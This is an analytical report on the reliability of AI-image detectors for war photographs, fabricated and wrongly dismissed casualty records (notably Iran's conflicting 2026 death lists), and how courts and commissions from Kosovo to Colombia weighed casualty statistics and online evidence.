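WITNESS, an organisation that helps people use video to defend human rights, runs a service that sends suspicious material to forensic experts. Its *Overview of TRIED* reports that over two years, some of the most advanced detection tools failed or gave unreliable results in 36% of cases. Experts most often blamed the material's low quality and heavy compression, followed by training data that didn't represent the people or content in question. In a third of cases they turned to other methods, such as examining metadata or tracing related accounts. For instance, the tools gave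 contradictory results for a photograph of a Ukrainian soldier supposedly giving a Nazi salute, and analysts settled the matter by hand.

That 36% is a poor guide to photographs, because only 5% of the cases were images and 64% were audio. The cases were also harder than average, because each had already puzzled a journalist or fact-checker.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation*, measured how sharing images affects the detection of AI-made ones. They took 10,000 real and 10,000 AI-made images, including scenes of war, and sent each through apps such as Telegram and WhatsApp two to six times. They also printed or displayed the images, then scanned or photographed them. The table gives the share of AI-made images that four of the 17 detectors caught.

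| Detector | Original file | After forwarding | After re-photographing or scanning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRCT | 93.5% | 92.8% | 64.3% |
| DIRE | 89.7% | 90.3% | 1.4% |
| DNF | 90.6% | 91.0% | 0.05% |
| AIDE | 79.0% | 74.7% | 76.0% |

Forwarding hardly affected these four, but the detector SAFE lost 97 percentage points. Re-photographing hurt performance more. DNF classified nearly every re-photographed image as real, so anyone could get a fake past it by photographing the image on a screen. AIDE held up best, but it had also wrongly flagged about a fifth of the real photographs in their original form. These results somewhat overstate the detectors' performance, because Li and colleagues had tuned nearly all of them on part of the same dataset.

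Detectors can also score well in laboratory tests by relying on the wrong clue. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) describes a test set in which all the real images shared one compression setting and all the fakes shared another, so a program could tell them apart by reading the start of the file, without looking at the picture. *Must You See Fakes to Catch Fakes?* (2026) removed the link between file format and authenticity and measured how often each detector ranked a fake as more suspicious than a real image. Guessing would score 50%. Two well-known detectors scored 49.7% and 48.6%, and a newer one, B-Free, scored 80.4%.

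The most relevant test for war photographs is *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026). It contains 600 AI-made or AI-edited images that had circulated online, mostly with claims about events, and 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. The largest category is public affairs and conflict. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of fakes caught and the share of real photographs accepted, so guessing gives 50%.

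| Tools | AI images caught | Real photographs wrongly flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten image detectors, average | 27.6% | 11.6% | 58.0% |
| Six language models trained for forensics, average | 38.7% | 17.8% | 60.4% |
| Eight general-purpose models, average | 51.9% | 5.6% | 73.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best of all 24 | 60.0% | 1.6% | 79.2% |

One of the image detectors averaged 95% on eight older tests but 60.6% on this one. The general-purpose models did better partly because they could use information about events. Kimi K3, for example, rejected a picture of the Hollywood sign on fire because it had information that the sign had survived the wildfire. Such information helps much less with a street in a besieged town than with a famous place. The models ran with little or no reasoning, so they might do better with more. On the other hand, the test contains only fakes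 that somebody had already exposed, and some models' training data may have included reports about them.

Agreement among tools is weak evidence that an image is real. For 37% of the AI images, at least three quarters of the 24 tools wrongly labeled the image "real". Pairing tools of different kinds caught some of the AI images that a single tool missed, but often flagged more real images as AI-generated. Of 80 pairs that combined an image detector with a general-purpose model, only 35 had a higher balanced accuracy than the general-purpose model alone.

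When Yu and colleagues cropped out the post surrounding each picture, image detectors caught 5 percentage points more fakes on average, but general-purpose models caught 12.8 points fewer. Cropping sometimes removed the image generator's watermark or a caption that made no sense, so an investigator should keep the whole post as well as the picture.

Small edits are the hardest to detect and probably the most dangerous for evidence. Yu and colleagues tested 20 edited images alongside their originals, and for 17 of the pairs, most tools accepted both versions as real. In one case, someone had removed two parked vehicles from a photograph and, according to Dazhong News, submitted it as proof that a fire hazard was gone. None of the 24 tools accepted the original and rejected the edit. Removing a weapon from beside a body, or changing a digit on a body bag, would be the same kind of edit.

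Even the best result in this test would be hard to use on a whole archive. Suppose 100 of 10,000 images are fake. At its rates in this test, Gemini would catch 60 of the fakes and wrongly flag about 155 real photographs, so nearly three quarters of the flagged images would be genuine. Deleting everything it flagged would do more harm than good, particularly when people already dismiss authentic pictures as AI-made. *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (2026) describes how some people did this with a photograph of the children's graves at Minab. Reviewers can reasonably use the flags to choose which images to examine first.

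### Footage that disappears

Social media platforms use automated filters to remove graphic and extremist material, and the filters can flag footage of a killing as either. In 2017 YouTube's filters took down thousands of videos of the Syrian war, including some from groups that were documenting it. If a filter removes a video at upload, investigators may never learn that it existed, so nobody outside the platform knows how much evidence is lost this way.

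Footage can be scarce for other reasons too. Alison Killing, senior reporter for visual investigations at the Financial Times, says in Columbia Journalism Review's *The future of visual investigations if we can't trust our eyes* that far less material has come out of Iran and Gaza than came out of Syria and Ukraine. She attributes this partly to people who commit abuses becoming more aware that video can expose them. Internet blackouts also keep footage from getting out. With fewer clips of an event to compare, investigators cannot match walls, trees and bystanders as they did at Kahrizak.

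Moderation damages casualty lists because graphic-content filters target the same close pictures of the dead that relatives need to identify someone. Capture-recapture can't make up for this if every list draws on the same platform.

Deletion also makes detection harder, because the file that survives is often a copy that someone saved, cropped or filmed off a screen, and many detectors do worst on such files. Investigators can limit the loss by saving the file and the whole post as soon as they find them. The Bangladesh archive also collects videos directly from protesters. This method doesn't depend on a platform keeping the videos online, but it reaches only people who know about the archive and trust it with their footage.

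## Invented victims and real victims called fake

Platforms that delete footage can keep a real death out of the record, while a fabricated record adds a death that never happened or a person who never existed. One exposed fabrication also gives officials a reason to dismiss the genuine names around it. It now takes almost no effort to invent a victim or to accuse a real one of being invented.

### How invented people get into a record

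The clearest documented case did not involve AI. Michelle Dukich, who matched the Sri Lankan names for HRDAG, once flagged a set of records from Sierra Leone before she knew where they came from, because the ages were suspiciously round and the narratives repeated themselves mechanically. HRDAG eventually discovered that the interviewer had made up interviews, and it removed the data from its research.

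People who document deaths honestly can also record invented victims by mistake. If one account posts a false name and ten others repeat it, anyone who treats the ten as separate sources will think the death is well corroborated. A program that collects obituaries or portraits from social media can pick up AI-generated ones. A language model can also make up missing details without being asked to, as GPT-4o mini did when it answered questions about four Colombian newspaper articles whose scanned text was unreadable.

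Some records describe a real death with false details. The Center for Human Rights in Iran (2026) reported that during the crackdown on protesters in January 2026, Iranian authorities forced families to say that their dead belonged to the Basij, a state militia, to inflate the number of casualties on the government's side. Checking that the person existed would not reveal the false affiliation.

Nobody appears to have confirmed a case of an AI-invented person on a casualty list or in a memorial archive. The closest example is an AI-generated picture of a funeral in Iran, discussed below, in which the shrouds carry portraits of children who never existed. The picture includes no names, so these children could more easily end up in a photographic memorial than on a casualty list.

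IBTimes UK's *Israeli-Linked Project Reportedly Using AI to Generate Fake Iranian Victims* (2026) offers only one piece of evidence for the victims in its title, an embedded social media post about a campaign video. Most of the article concerns PRISONBREAK, a network of more than 50 fake accounts on X that researchers at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab exposed. On 23 June 2025, minutes after Israel struck Evin Prison in Tehran, one of the accounts posted a generated video of the strike. The network also faked the likenesses of three real Iranian singers whom the government had persecuted. These fabrications misrepresented real events and people but added no invented victims to a list of the dead.

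### Whether generated records would show the same signs

Rounded ages can suggest that records were invented, but they don't prove it. If final digits were evenly spread, a fifth of all ages would end in 0 or 5, or about ten in a set of 50 records. Someone inventing ages might easily produce 25. But relatives and neighbours also guess at ages and round them, so an excess is suspicious only if it is larger than in other interviewers' records from the same area. A fabricator who asks a language model for realistic ages, or copies them from a census table, would pass this test.

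Repetition is more likely to remain a sign of fabrication. A model given the same instruction several hundred times tends to reuse names, phrases and the order of events, so a lazy fabricator would leave much the same pattern as the interviewer in Sierra Leone. A careful one could reduce the repetition by asking for variety or giving the model genuine testimony to imitate.

Repeated wording has also become a less reliable sign that accounts are invented. If an organisation uses a language model to translate or summarise its interviews, genuine accounts will start to share wording. An analyst who saw only the summaries might then dismiss real victims as fake. The original recordings, if they exist, would show whether the interviewees used the same words.

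Dukich also considers whether records overlap, as well as their wording. She writes that fake data "usually does not", whereas in her experience authentic records tend to, because families speak to several organisations and witnesses talk to neighbours, journalists and churches.

### What overlap can and can't show

Treating a record as suspect because it appears on only one list doesn't work for individual people. About 60% of the killings that the four main Syrian groups documented were on only one group's list. In the Gaza study, 25,621 of the 29,271 people (88%) were on only one list. Applying the rule would mean doubting most of the recorded deaths in both wars.

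Checking for overlap with another list works much better for a batch of records from one interviewer than for a single record. If each real victim has a 12.5% chance of being on another list, as in Gaza, and the chances are independent, a batch of ten genuine records will have no overlap about one time in four, so a lack of overlap is weak evidence of a problem. For a batch of 50, it happens about one time in 800, and an analyst would be right to ask questions.

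But the chances often aren't independent. In the Syrian province of Tartus, where one group recorded nearly all the documented killings, a strict overlap test would have marked most of the victims as invented. The test makes sense only where other recorders were also working.

A fabricated record can also appear on several groups' lists if they copy it from the same web page. When groups learn of a real death separately, their records usually differ a little, as the three Syrian entries for Zainab do in date and place. Records that agree on every detail suggest copying, though people also copy true records.

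### Four counts of Iran's dead

The killings in Iran in January 2026 are a hard test of the rule, because groups that distrust each other compiled lists of the dead at about the same time. Protests began on 28 December 2025, and security forces killed most of the victims on 8 and 9 January, as the authorities cut off the internet. The war with the United States and Israel began seven weeks later.

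The president's office put the death toll at 3,117. At the start of February it published 2,986 names and attributed the difference to 131 unidentified bodies. The list includes each person's name, the father's first name and the last six digits of a ten-digit identity number. According to Al Jazeera, it omits where, when and how people died and doesn't distinguish protesters from security forces. At least 25 names appear more than once with identical identity numbers.

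HRANA, the news agency of a US-based Iranian rights group, counted 7,007 deaths in the first fifty days. HRANA's *The Crimson Winter* (2026) divides them into 6,488 protesters, 236 children, 76 other civilians and 207 members of the military and government forces. Another 11,744 cases were still under review.

HRANA withholds names where publication could endanger relatives or witnesses. AVA Today's *HRANA publishes the names of more than seven thousand people killed* (2026) mistakenly reports that all 7,007 names are public. *A Name-Based Reckoning*, by the National Iranian American Council, a Washington advocacy group, puts the number of published names at 4,555.

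Iran International, a Persian-language broadcaster abroad that opposes the government, asked the public for documentation and within 20 days had information on 6,634 deaths. Iran Human Rights, an Oslo-based group, requires at least two independent sources, so it worked more slowly and stopped issuing daily figures during the crackdown. In September it published more than 4,200 names, according to Radio Farda's *سازمان حقوق بشر ایران فهرست بیش از ۴۲۰۰ کشتهٔ اعتراضات دی‌ماه* (2026).

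| Source | Deaths counted | Names made public |
|---|---|---|
| President's office | 3,117 | 2,986, later 3,038 |
| HRANA | 7,007 | 4,555 |
| Iran International | 6,634 | 1,141 with details by early February |
| Iran Human Rights | more than 4,200 | more than 4,200 |

### Two overlaps that can't both be right

Iran International reported that fewer than 100 of its 6,634 people were on the government's list. By contrast, Iran Human Rights' director, Mahmood Amiry-Moghaddam, says in RFE/RL's *Iran Publishes Protest Death List, But Rights Groups Say Toll Is Far* that roughly half of the victims his group had confirmed were missing from the list.

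The two-list formula gives an estimate of total deaths from each statement. Iran International's figures give 6,634 × 2,986 / 100, or about 198,000 deaths, and more if the overlap was below 100. Amiry-Moghaddam's statement implies that the official list covers about half of the dead, which gives 2,986 / 0.5, or about 6,000 deaths. Both estimates are for the same killings and use the same official list, but the first is about 33 times the second.

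Neither figure is a usable estimate. The higher one is more than five times Iran International's own claim of at least 36,500 deaths. If 36,500 people had died and the lists were independent, the lists would have shared about 540 names. The lower figure is below the number of deaths HRANA had already confirmed. It also depends on the words "roughly half". If the share missing from the official list was between 40% and 60%, the total would be between about 5,000 and 7,500.

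### Why the overlaps differ so much

The government left people off the president's list of the dead. Radio Farda reports that Iran Human Rights found at least 27 people on lists from local governors' offices, and 20 others in state media, who were missing from the president's list. These 47 cases are strong evidence because the state itself had acknowledged the deaths.

Comparing the lengths of the lists, without matching names, shows that the omissions were much larger. HRANA has published 1,517 more names than the 3,038 on the updated official list, so if its names are real and distinct, at least 1,517 of them are missing from the government's list. NIAC instead subtracts the official toll of 3,117 and presents the result, 1,438, as the number of additional people identified. That figure is too low unless everyone in the official toll is also among HRANA's names.

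Different periods could explain some of the gap, since NIAC describes the official toll as covering only 8 and 9 January. But Iran Human Rights dates 3,356 of its victims to those two days, 239 more than the official toll.

However, omission doesn't explain why the two overlaps differ. If the official list had left out half of the dead at random, it should include about half the names on every other reliable list, whoever compiled that list.

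**Failed matching.** Iran International collected names, photographs, cities of residence and accounts of each death. The official list has names, fathers' names and partial identity numbers. Unless families also gave Iran International fathers' names or identity numbers, the two records could be matched only by the victim's own name.

Computer comparisons of Persian names can miss matches. The letters *kaf* and *ye* each have separate Arabic and Persian codes, though the characters look nearly the same on a screen. A search for exact matches would treat Karimi, a common surname that uses both letters, as two different names if the lists encoded it differently. Differences in spacing, titles and nicknames cause the same problem. Iran International's statement doesn't explain how it compared the lists, so readers can't tell whether this happened, but an error of this kind could hide nearly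 every match.

Even if every list gave a place, it would be an imperfect way to match entries. Hengaw (2026), a Kurdish rights group, verified the identities of 330 people killed in Tehran Province and found that at least 170 were originally from other provinces. One source might list such a person under Tehran and another under the family's home town.

The result depends heavily on the matching. If the true overlap were 1,500 instead of 100, the formula would give about 13,000 deaths rather than 198,000.

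The lists may not be independent. Families who trusted an opposition broadcaster may have been the least likely to deal with the authorities, which would reduce the overlap. Iran Human Rights' requirement of two sources has the opposite effect, because it favours well-documented deaths, which were probably also the easiest for officials to register.

The group may now use the official list as a source. In September it set aside 324 cases that rested on one *unofficial* source, which suggests that it accepts a name from one official source. If so, its newer list will overlap with the government's partly because it draws on the government's list, and the two can't be used for capture-recapture.

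Iranian officials have called the higher figures fabricated, and an open call for submissions can attract inventions, including some from people who want to discredit the list. But fabrication alone would have to be on an implausible scale to explain why fewer than 100 of the 6,634 people on Iran International's list matched the government's. If half of the real people on Iran International's list were also on the government's, fewer than 200 would be real. Even if 25,000 people had died and the official list covered only 12% of them, fewer than about 840 would be real. Iran International had by then published details of 1,141 people, which relatives and neighbours could check.

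Failed matching is therefore the most likely main cause of the low overlap, perhaps along with some dependence between the lists, so the overlap is poor evidence that anyone invented victims. It also does not show which list is at fault. Fewer than 100 matches is only 1.5% of Iran International's list and 3.3% of the government's, so both would look fake by Dukich's rule.

A better test would be to look for Iran International's 1,141 names in the lists published by HRANA and Iran Human Rights. All three groups depend heavily on families and witnesses, so if the people are real, a good share of them should appear on the other lists. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

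Some other estimates of the total are as weak as the two-list ones. Iran Human Rights' *Iran Protests Death Toll* (2026) notes that the authorities had announced only 12% of the executions the group recorded over five years, and suggests that the same pattern would put the toll at around 25,000. But the state may hide executions and street killings at different rates. In 2024 it acknowledged 15 of the 503 drug-related executions that the group verified. Applying that rate to the official toll of 3,117 would give about 105,000 deaths.

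The serial numbers on body bags at the Kahrizak morgue are better evidence than lists of names, because invented names cannot affect them. According to ASL19's *Factnameh Confirms At Least 950 Bodies in Just Two Days at Tehran* (2026), state television titled its report on those numbers "An Autopsy of a Lie". Factnameh used the numbers to count at least 950 bodies in two days at that morgue alone, of which at most about 100 would have been ordinary deaths. Hengaw's 330 names for all of Tehran Province are well under half of the rest. Some of the bodies may have come from outside the province, but the named lists are still more likely to be too short than too long.

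### Real evidence dismissed as fake

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, US strikes hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian authorities reported around 170 deaths, at least 110 of them schoolchildren. A few days later the foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, posted a photograph of rows of small, freshly dug graves.

Some opposition accounts in the Iranian diaspora called the photograph AI-generated. In India, a lawyer with a large following wrote that it showed Indonesia during the Covid pandemic. That post had more than 600,000 views when Alt News (2026) checked it. Alt News compared images of the burial site with Google Maps and identified it as the Minab cemetery. It also found the photograph on the Reuters website, but Reuters had credited it to an Iranian government department and a news agency, so the map match is better evidence.

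Others made the same kind of claim about the strike itself. DW found authentic footage of the destroyed building circulating with the false claim that it showed a 2014 attack on a school in Peshawar, Pakistan. Denials like this don't require AI, because an old photograph or a false location is enough.

Meanwhile, an AI-generated picture of the funeral spread as genuine. It shows people leaning over rows of shrouded bodies, and the British MP Zarah Sultana was among those who shared it. The digital forensics expert Siwei Lyu told Full Fact that several shrouds carried identical portraits and that other portraits were featureless smears. According to Lead Stories' *Image Of Bodies Wrapped In White Fabric Does NOT Show Mass Funeral* (2026), the account that seems to have posted it first later said it had shared the image "symbolically to reflect the scale of the tragedy".

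The strike and the graves were real, but the fake picture made the deaths easier to deny, because anyone who wanted to doubt them could point to it. The person who posted it may have meant well.

The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron use the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage guilty people gain as more people learn that convincing fakes exist, which makes it easier to dismiss authentic evidence as fake. The name is slightly misleading, because many of those who repeat the accusation probably believe it. Mahsa Alimardani and Afsaneh Rigot point out that the Iranian state had long dismissed evidence of its own violence as foreign fabrication. At Minab, evidence from Iranian officials was dismissed in the same way.

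People have raised the same doubts about pictures from Gaza. Rigot and Alimardani describe Saeed Ismail, a displaced 22-year-old who was raising money online to feed his family. Bluesky users decided he was AI-generated because the embroidered English on his blanket was garbled, as it often is on cheap textiles, and he spent hours insisting he was real.

In April 2024, somebody manipulated a photograph of an injured man at Al Shifa Hospital. Altered photographs of real victims are particularly difficult for people documenting atrocities. Rejecting the file may be right, but the alteration doesn't show whether the man was injured. Unless the original is found, critics can use the fact that the picture was altered to claim falsely that the victim was fake.

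Chatbots often misjudge war photographs, which can make these disputes worse. AAP FactCheck cites an analysis of more than 100,000 posts on X, which found that Grok struggled to check facts during the war of June 2025.

Doubt about reported deaths can also put people in danger. Alimardani and Rigot write that in June 2025 some Iranians assumed their government was inventing or exaggerating the death toll, and did not believe the strikes were dangerous until they saw the results themselves. Decades of official lies caused most of this mistrust, and AI-generated alerts and spoofed official messages added to it.

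### Which harm is larger

On present evidence, people have done more harm by wrongly calling real victims and real evidence fake than by adding AI-invented victims to casualty lists. The false accusations are documented and reached large audiences, while no AI-invented victim has been confirmed on a casualty list.

Comparing invented victims with real victims called fake is lopsided, because accusations are public and successful inventions stay hidden. The absence of confirmed cases of invented victims would be more reassuring if recorders regularly published how many submissions they had rejected as fabricated. The summary of HRANA's report mentions screening for AI-generated content but gives no such number. The harm from false accusations is also hard to measure. The number of views of a post doesn't show how many people changed their minds, and none of these cases shows that an accusation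 led to a name being removed from a list.

Fabrication could explain the whole gap between HRANA's published names and Iran's official list only if a third of HRANA's names were false, and nothing suggests a share close to that. The government's omissions, which did not require AI, are by far the largest documented error in these lists.

The number of invented victims could grow quickly. The interviewer in Sierra Leone had to write every false statement by hand. Iran International takes submissions through a chatbot, and one person with a language model could now send it thousands of plausible victims, each with a fake photo and an invented grieving cousin. A government might do this deliberately, wait for the list to be published, and then reveal that it had made up those victims.

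Stricter entry rules would exclude many of these invented victims, but also real people whose families dared to speak to only one organisation. To avoid choosing between these errors, Iran Human Rights published its 324 single-source cases in an appendix, where relatives can find them and critics can't claim that they inflate the total.

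## How courts and commissions have treated casualty statistics and digital evidence

Officials who call a list of the dead fabricated seldom have to answer questions about it. In a trial, the accused can cross-examine whoever compiled the figures, and prosecutors can test the accused's explanation. Judges first decide whether to admit a piece of evidence and, after hearing everything else, how much weight to give it. In the best-known cases, they admitted casualty statistics fairly readily but relied mainly on witnesses and documents.

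### Kosovo: what caused the deaths and the exodus

In the spring of 1999, while NATO bombed Yugoslavia, hundreds of thousands of Kosovo Albanians fled to Albania and Macedonia, and thousands died. Nobody disputed that people had left in huge numbers. The Yugoslav president, Slobodan Milošević, blamed the bombing and the Kosovo Liberation Army (KLA), an Albanian guerrilla force, while prosecutors at the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), in The Hague, blamed Yugoslav and Serbian forces.

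Patrick Ball, a statistician and co-founder of HRDAG, testified for the prosecution in 2002. He used records of killings from exhumations and from interviews by three organisations, along with Albanian border registers showing when people had left. According to Dawn, he estimated that about 10,500 people had died. He compared the timing of the deaths and departures with the actions of NATO, the KLA and Yugoslav forces. If bombing had driven people out, for example, departures should have risen after the strikes. Ball described statistics as a discipline of disproof. He could reject an explanation that didn't fit the dates, but left it to others to prove the one that did.

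The judges were uneasy about Ball's analysis. IWPR's *Expert Study Supports Prosecution Case* explains that the individual methods were well established, but nobody had applied them to human rights violations in a war. The analysis also came close to answering the question the judges had to decide. They asked for Ball's data so that independent experts could examine it, and he agreed.

Milošević, who defended himself, used part of his cross-examination of Ball to list the sponsors of Ball's employer, including the Ford Foundation and an agency of the German Catholic Church (ICTY, 2002). The funding might suggest a motive for bias, but it doesn't show a mistake in the analysis. Prosecutors briefly recalled Ball in 2003 over corrections to his report. Milošević died in 2006, before the trial ended, so the judges never said how much weight they gave the estimates.

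Ball testified again at the trial of six senior Serbian and Yugoslav officials, where the defence hired its own statistician, Eric Fruits. SENSE's *Expert Versus Expert* (2008) reports that Fruits criticised the data on what the army, the police, NATO and the KLA had been doing, and concluded that none of Ball's key findings held up. When a prosecutor asked, it emerged that Fruits had not tried to find out why the Albanians left, because the defence had hired him only to assess Ball's report.

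Fruits had good reason to question the records of NATO strikes. If they were incomplete, a real link between strikes and departures could look weak or disappear, and Ball might reject a true explanation. In one exchange published by ICTY, a witness disputed Ball's statement that there were relatively few strikes from 2 to 4 April because of bad weather. Killings and departures peaked in those days, so if there were many strikes, the peak would be much weaker evidence against the bombing explanation. But the possibility that the data are wrong doesn't show that better data would change the result.

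The second volume of ICTY's *Judgement* (February 2009) finds that the deliberate actions of Yugoslav and Serbian forces caused at least 700,000 Kosovo Albanians to leave. Its explanation of why they left does not mention Ball's report. The judges relied on witnesses from 13 municipalities, including former soldiers who admitted expelling people, and took the numbers from the Serbian police's own border reports. They gave little weight to officers who said that refugees had told them they were fleeing NATO, partly because refugees might not have told uniformed officers the truth.

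They also made two comparisons of their own. NATO hit Belgrade hardest, yet far fewer people left Belgrade than left Kosovo. The KLA had been fighting since mid-1998 without causing a similar exodus. This is much the same reasoning as Ball's, with less precise data, but anyone in the courtroom could follow it.

The tribunal's standards of evidence help explain why an estimate could play only a limited part. The first volume of the ICTY's *Judgement* (2009) says that the judges assessed experts by their competence, their methods, their closeness to the side that called them, and how well their findings fit the other evidence. Circumstantial evidence could support a conviction only if guilt was the one reasonable conclusion, so ruling out two explanations was not enough if a third was still plausible.

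A documented death isn't necessarily a proven crime. Forensic reports and a witness established that nine named people died in the village of Dubrava in May 1999. The judges attributed only two of the deaths to Yugoslav and Serbian forces, because they had direct evidence of how those two people died and who killed them. All nine belong on a casualty list, and a statistician might reasonably attribute most of the deaths to the forces attacking the village, but a criminal court can't convict on that basis.

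### Whether a court will hear a statistician

A week after that verdict, a different panel considered whether Ball could testify against Vlastimir Đorđević, a senior Serbian police official. The defence called his methods speculative, his data incomplete and Ball biased, citing a disparaging remark he had made about Milošević at a 2001 conference. ICTY's *Decision on Defence Notice Under Rule 94bis* (2009) rejects the request to exclude him.

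The judges noted that the report described Kosovo as a whole and not particular crimes, but thought it could still help them. They took specialists' review of it as a sign that the method was accepted. They found its sources numerous and varied, and said the defence hadn't shown that better ones would have changed the result. They thought the remark might indicate bias against Milošević, but the defence hadn't explained how this affected the work, and could ask Ball about it in court.

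The same decision excluded Philip Coo, a military analyst who had worked for the prosecutor's office, because he had helped interview suspects and witnesses in a closely related case and the judges couldn't be confident that he was impartial. Working for one side doesn't by itself disqualify an expert. The demographer Helge Brunborg had also worked in the prosecutor's office, and he remained on the list of experts. But Coo had helped to build the case on which he was supposed to give an independent opinion. Groups that document deaths should probably keep their statisticians out of witness interviews for the same reason.

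### Srebrenica: checking a list for the living

In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces took Srebrenica, which the UN had declared a safe area, and killed thousands of Muslim men and boys. Relatives reported the missing to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and to Physicians for Human Rights (PHR), an American group that also collected information to help identify bodies. The tribunal asked Brunborg to check how many people were missing.

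Ball had to estimate deaths that nobody had reported, whereas the task for Srebrenica was to check whether the reported deaths were real. *Accounting for Genocide* (Brunborg, Lyngstad and Urdal, 2003) identified the victims individually and concluded that at least 7,475 people were killed, including more than a third of the Muslim men whom the 1991 census had counted in Srebrenica.

Merging the two lists was the first step. In testimony quoted by the Srebrenica Genocide Blog (2009), Brunborg says that 5,712 people were on both lists and 1,586 were only on the ICRC's. Subtracting both figures from the published total leaves about 177 people who were only on PHR's.

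The 1991 census, taken before the war, could show whether a listed person had existed, and it helped to resolve entries with incomplete details. The 1997 and 1998 voter rolls helped to identify survivors, since anyone who had registered to vote was probably alive. Brunborg also removed six people whom the ICRC had reported alive. At most a very small number of those still listed could have been living.

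The voter check could not find every survivor, because it is also record linkage. Suppose 100 people on the list were alive, 70 of them had registered to vote, and the matching found 90% of those 70. The check would find 63 survivors, so the true number would be about 1.6 times the number found. That is still a small number if the check finds only a handful. A false match has the opposite effect, since it removes a dead man from the list because a living man has a similar name and date of birth.

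Defence lawyers kept asking about these checks for years. At the trial of the Bosnian Serb commander Ratko Mladić, his lawyer asked whether Brunborg had used official registers of births and deaths. According to the ICTY transcript, Brunborg replied that Bosnia had no electronic registers of that kind and that the census was the most solid source. By then the number of missing had risen to 7,692, and Detektor (2013) reports that investigators had established 66.7% of them were dead.

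The International Commission on Missing Persons (ICMP) provided a test that didn't depend on names by comparing DNA from exhumed bones with blood samples from relatives. By November 2008 it had sent the prosecutors records of about 5,500 identified people. With this evidence, the judges in the trial of Vujadin Popović and other Bosnian Serb officers found in 2010 that at least 5,336 identified people had died in the executions, and that the number could be as high as 7,826.

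Few wars leave such good material for checking a list. Syria's last full census before its war was in 2004, and many of its missing are still in unopened graves. Without a reliable register of the living, a court is much less able to detect invented people or survivors listed as dead.

### Guatemala: a rate as evidence of genocide

General José Efraín Ríos Montt ruled Guatemala for 17 months in 1982 and 1983, during a civil war in which the army destroyed many Maya villages. At his trial in 2013, prosecutors had to prove an intent to destroy the Maya Ixil, at least in part, as a group. The total number of deaths could not prove this intent, because a war can kill many people without anyone intending genocide.

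Ball testified about rates instead. International Justice Monitor's *Prosecution experts testify on psychological, cultural, statistical and gender issues* reports his finding that the army killed 5.5% of the indigenous population of three Ixil towns between April 1982 and July 1983, a much higher rate than among other residents. When he testified again in 2018, HRDAG put the rates at 5% for indigenous residents and 0.7% for others, which made an indigenous person about seven times as likely to be killed.

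Missing records are unlikely to explain a gap that large. The two rates would be equal only if the analysis had found all the indigenous victims and only one in seven of the non-indigenous ones. Poor rural families who spoke Ixil were probably harder for recorders to reach, so the real gap may have been wider.

The rates show whom the army killed but not why. Soldiers might have killed more Ixil because the guerrillas were active where the Ixil lived, though the comparison within the same three towns weakens that explanation. The court did not base its finding of intent on statistics. *File #130510 Barrios Verdict*, a published text of the verdict, discusses the army's treatment of the Ixil as guerrillas and then says that Ball's figure "confirms the numbers presented by the victims". The judges used the figure to support the testimony, much as the ICTY might have done in Kosovo.

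The judges convicted Ríos Montt of genocide and crimes against humanity, but the Constitutional Court annulled the verdict ten days later on procedural grounds, and he died in April 2018 during a second trial. That September another court ruled that the Ixil had suffered genocide, in a case over 1,771 deaths, according to YubaNet (2018), but it acquitted the other defendant, the former intelligence chief José Mauricio Rodríguez Sánchez. A court can accept that a group suffered genocide and still find too little evidence to convict a particular defendant. Casualty statistics help much more in establishing the genocide than in proving an individual's guilt.

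### Colombia's two sets of numbers

A truth commission doesn't have to prove anyone's guilt, so it can publish an uncertain total without risking an unjust conviction. Colombia's commission, which reported in 2022, worked with HRDAG and the Special Jurisdiction for Peace, a court created by the 2016 peace agreement. They linked records in 112 databases from state bodies, victims' groups and other organisations, then used multiple systems estimation.

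The commission then published both kinds of figure.

| Violation | Period | Documented victims | Estimated total, up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killings | 1985 to 2018 | 450,664 | 800,000 |
| Forced disappearances | 1985 to 2016 | 121,768 | 210,000 |
| Kidnappings | 1990 to 2018 | 50,770 | 80,000 |

Publishing them side by side makes it harder to mistake an estimate for a list of names. But the estimates are round numbers that the commission said the totals could reach. Newspapers could easily repeat 800,000 as if it were the best guess. A range for each would have been more useful to most readers.

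The documented figure for killings, 450,664, also depends partly on a statistical model. Many records didn't say whether a death was part of the armed conflict, and Colombia also had a very high rate of ordinary murder. The analysts filled in the missing details statistically, producing many versions of the data to reflect the uncertainty, which is a reasonable way to deal with the gaps. The resulting figure is far higher than the 262,197 deaths that the state's National Center for Historical Memory had counted for the longer period from 1958 to 2018.

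HRDAG released the data without names, along with software for repeating the calculations. Outside researchers can therefore test the choices that affect the totals, as they did in the dispute over Peru, but they cannot test the matching.

### Photographs and video at the International Criminal Court

International courts have no juries, so their judges worry less than American ones about hearing unreliable evidence. Judges at the International Criminal Court (ICC) can rule on whether an item is relevant or admissible, but they have often put off doing so. In several trials, including that of Dominic Ongwen, a commander of the Lord's Resistance Army in Uganda, they treated nearly all the evidence as "submitted" and assessed it when they wrote the judgment.

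Courts save a great deal of argument by waiting until the end of a trial to decide how much weight each item of evidence deserves. McDermott notes in *The Tribunals' Fact-Finding Legacy* that the Yugoslavia and Rwanda tribunals assessed millions of pages of written evidence in judging 185 defendants, and no court could hold a hearing on each page. But the defence doesn't know during the trial which items the judges will take seriously. That would be a bigger problem with a table of 50,000 casualty records extracted by a language model, because the defence could check only some of them and would have to guess which ones mattered.

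The ICC's best-known case built on online videos never reached trial. In August 2017 its judges issued an arrest warrant for Mahmoud al-Werfalli, a Libyan commander, over seven incidents in which 33 people died. The main evidence was videos, many of them from social media, that appeared to show him shooting prisoners or ordering others to shoot them. An arrest warrant requires only "reasonable grounds to believe", the same standard that OHCHR uses for recording a death. Gunmen killed al-Werfalli in 2021, so his lawyers never challenged the videos at trial, where guilt must be proved beyond reasonable doubt.

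### The Berkeley Protocol

OHCHR and the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote the Berkeley Protocol for people who collect evidence online. They released it in 2020 and published the final version in 2022. It doesn't bind any court, but it gives lawyers a standard for judging an investigator's work.

For each item, the investigator should save:

- the web address, the page's source code and an image of the full page
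- the photograph or video itself, with any metadata the file contains
- the surrounding material, such as comments and the uploader's details
- who collected it, when, and from which computer address
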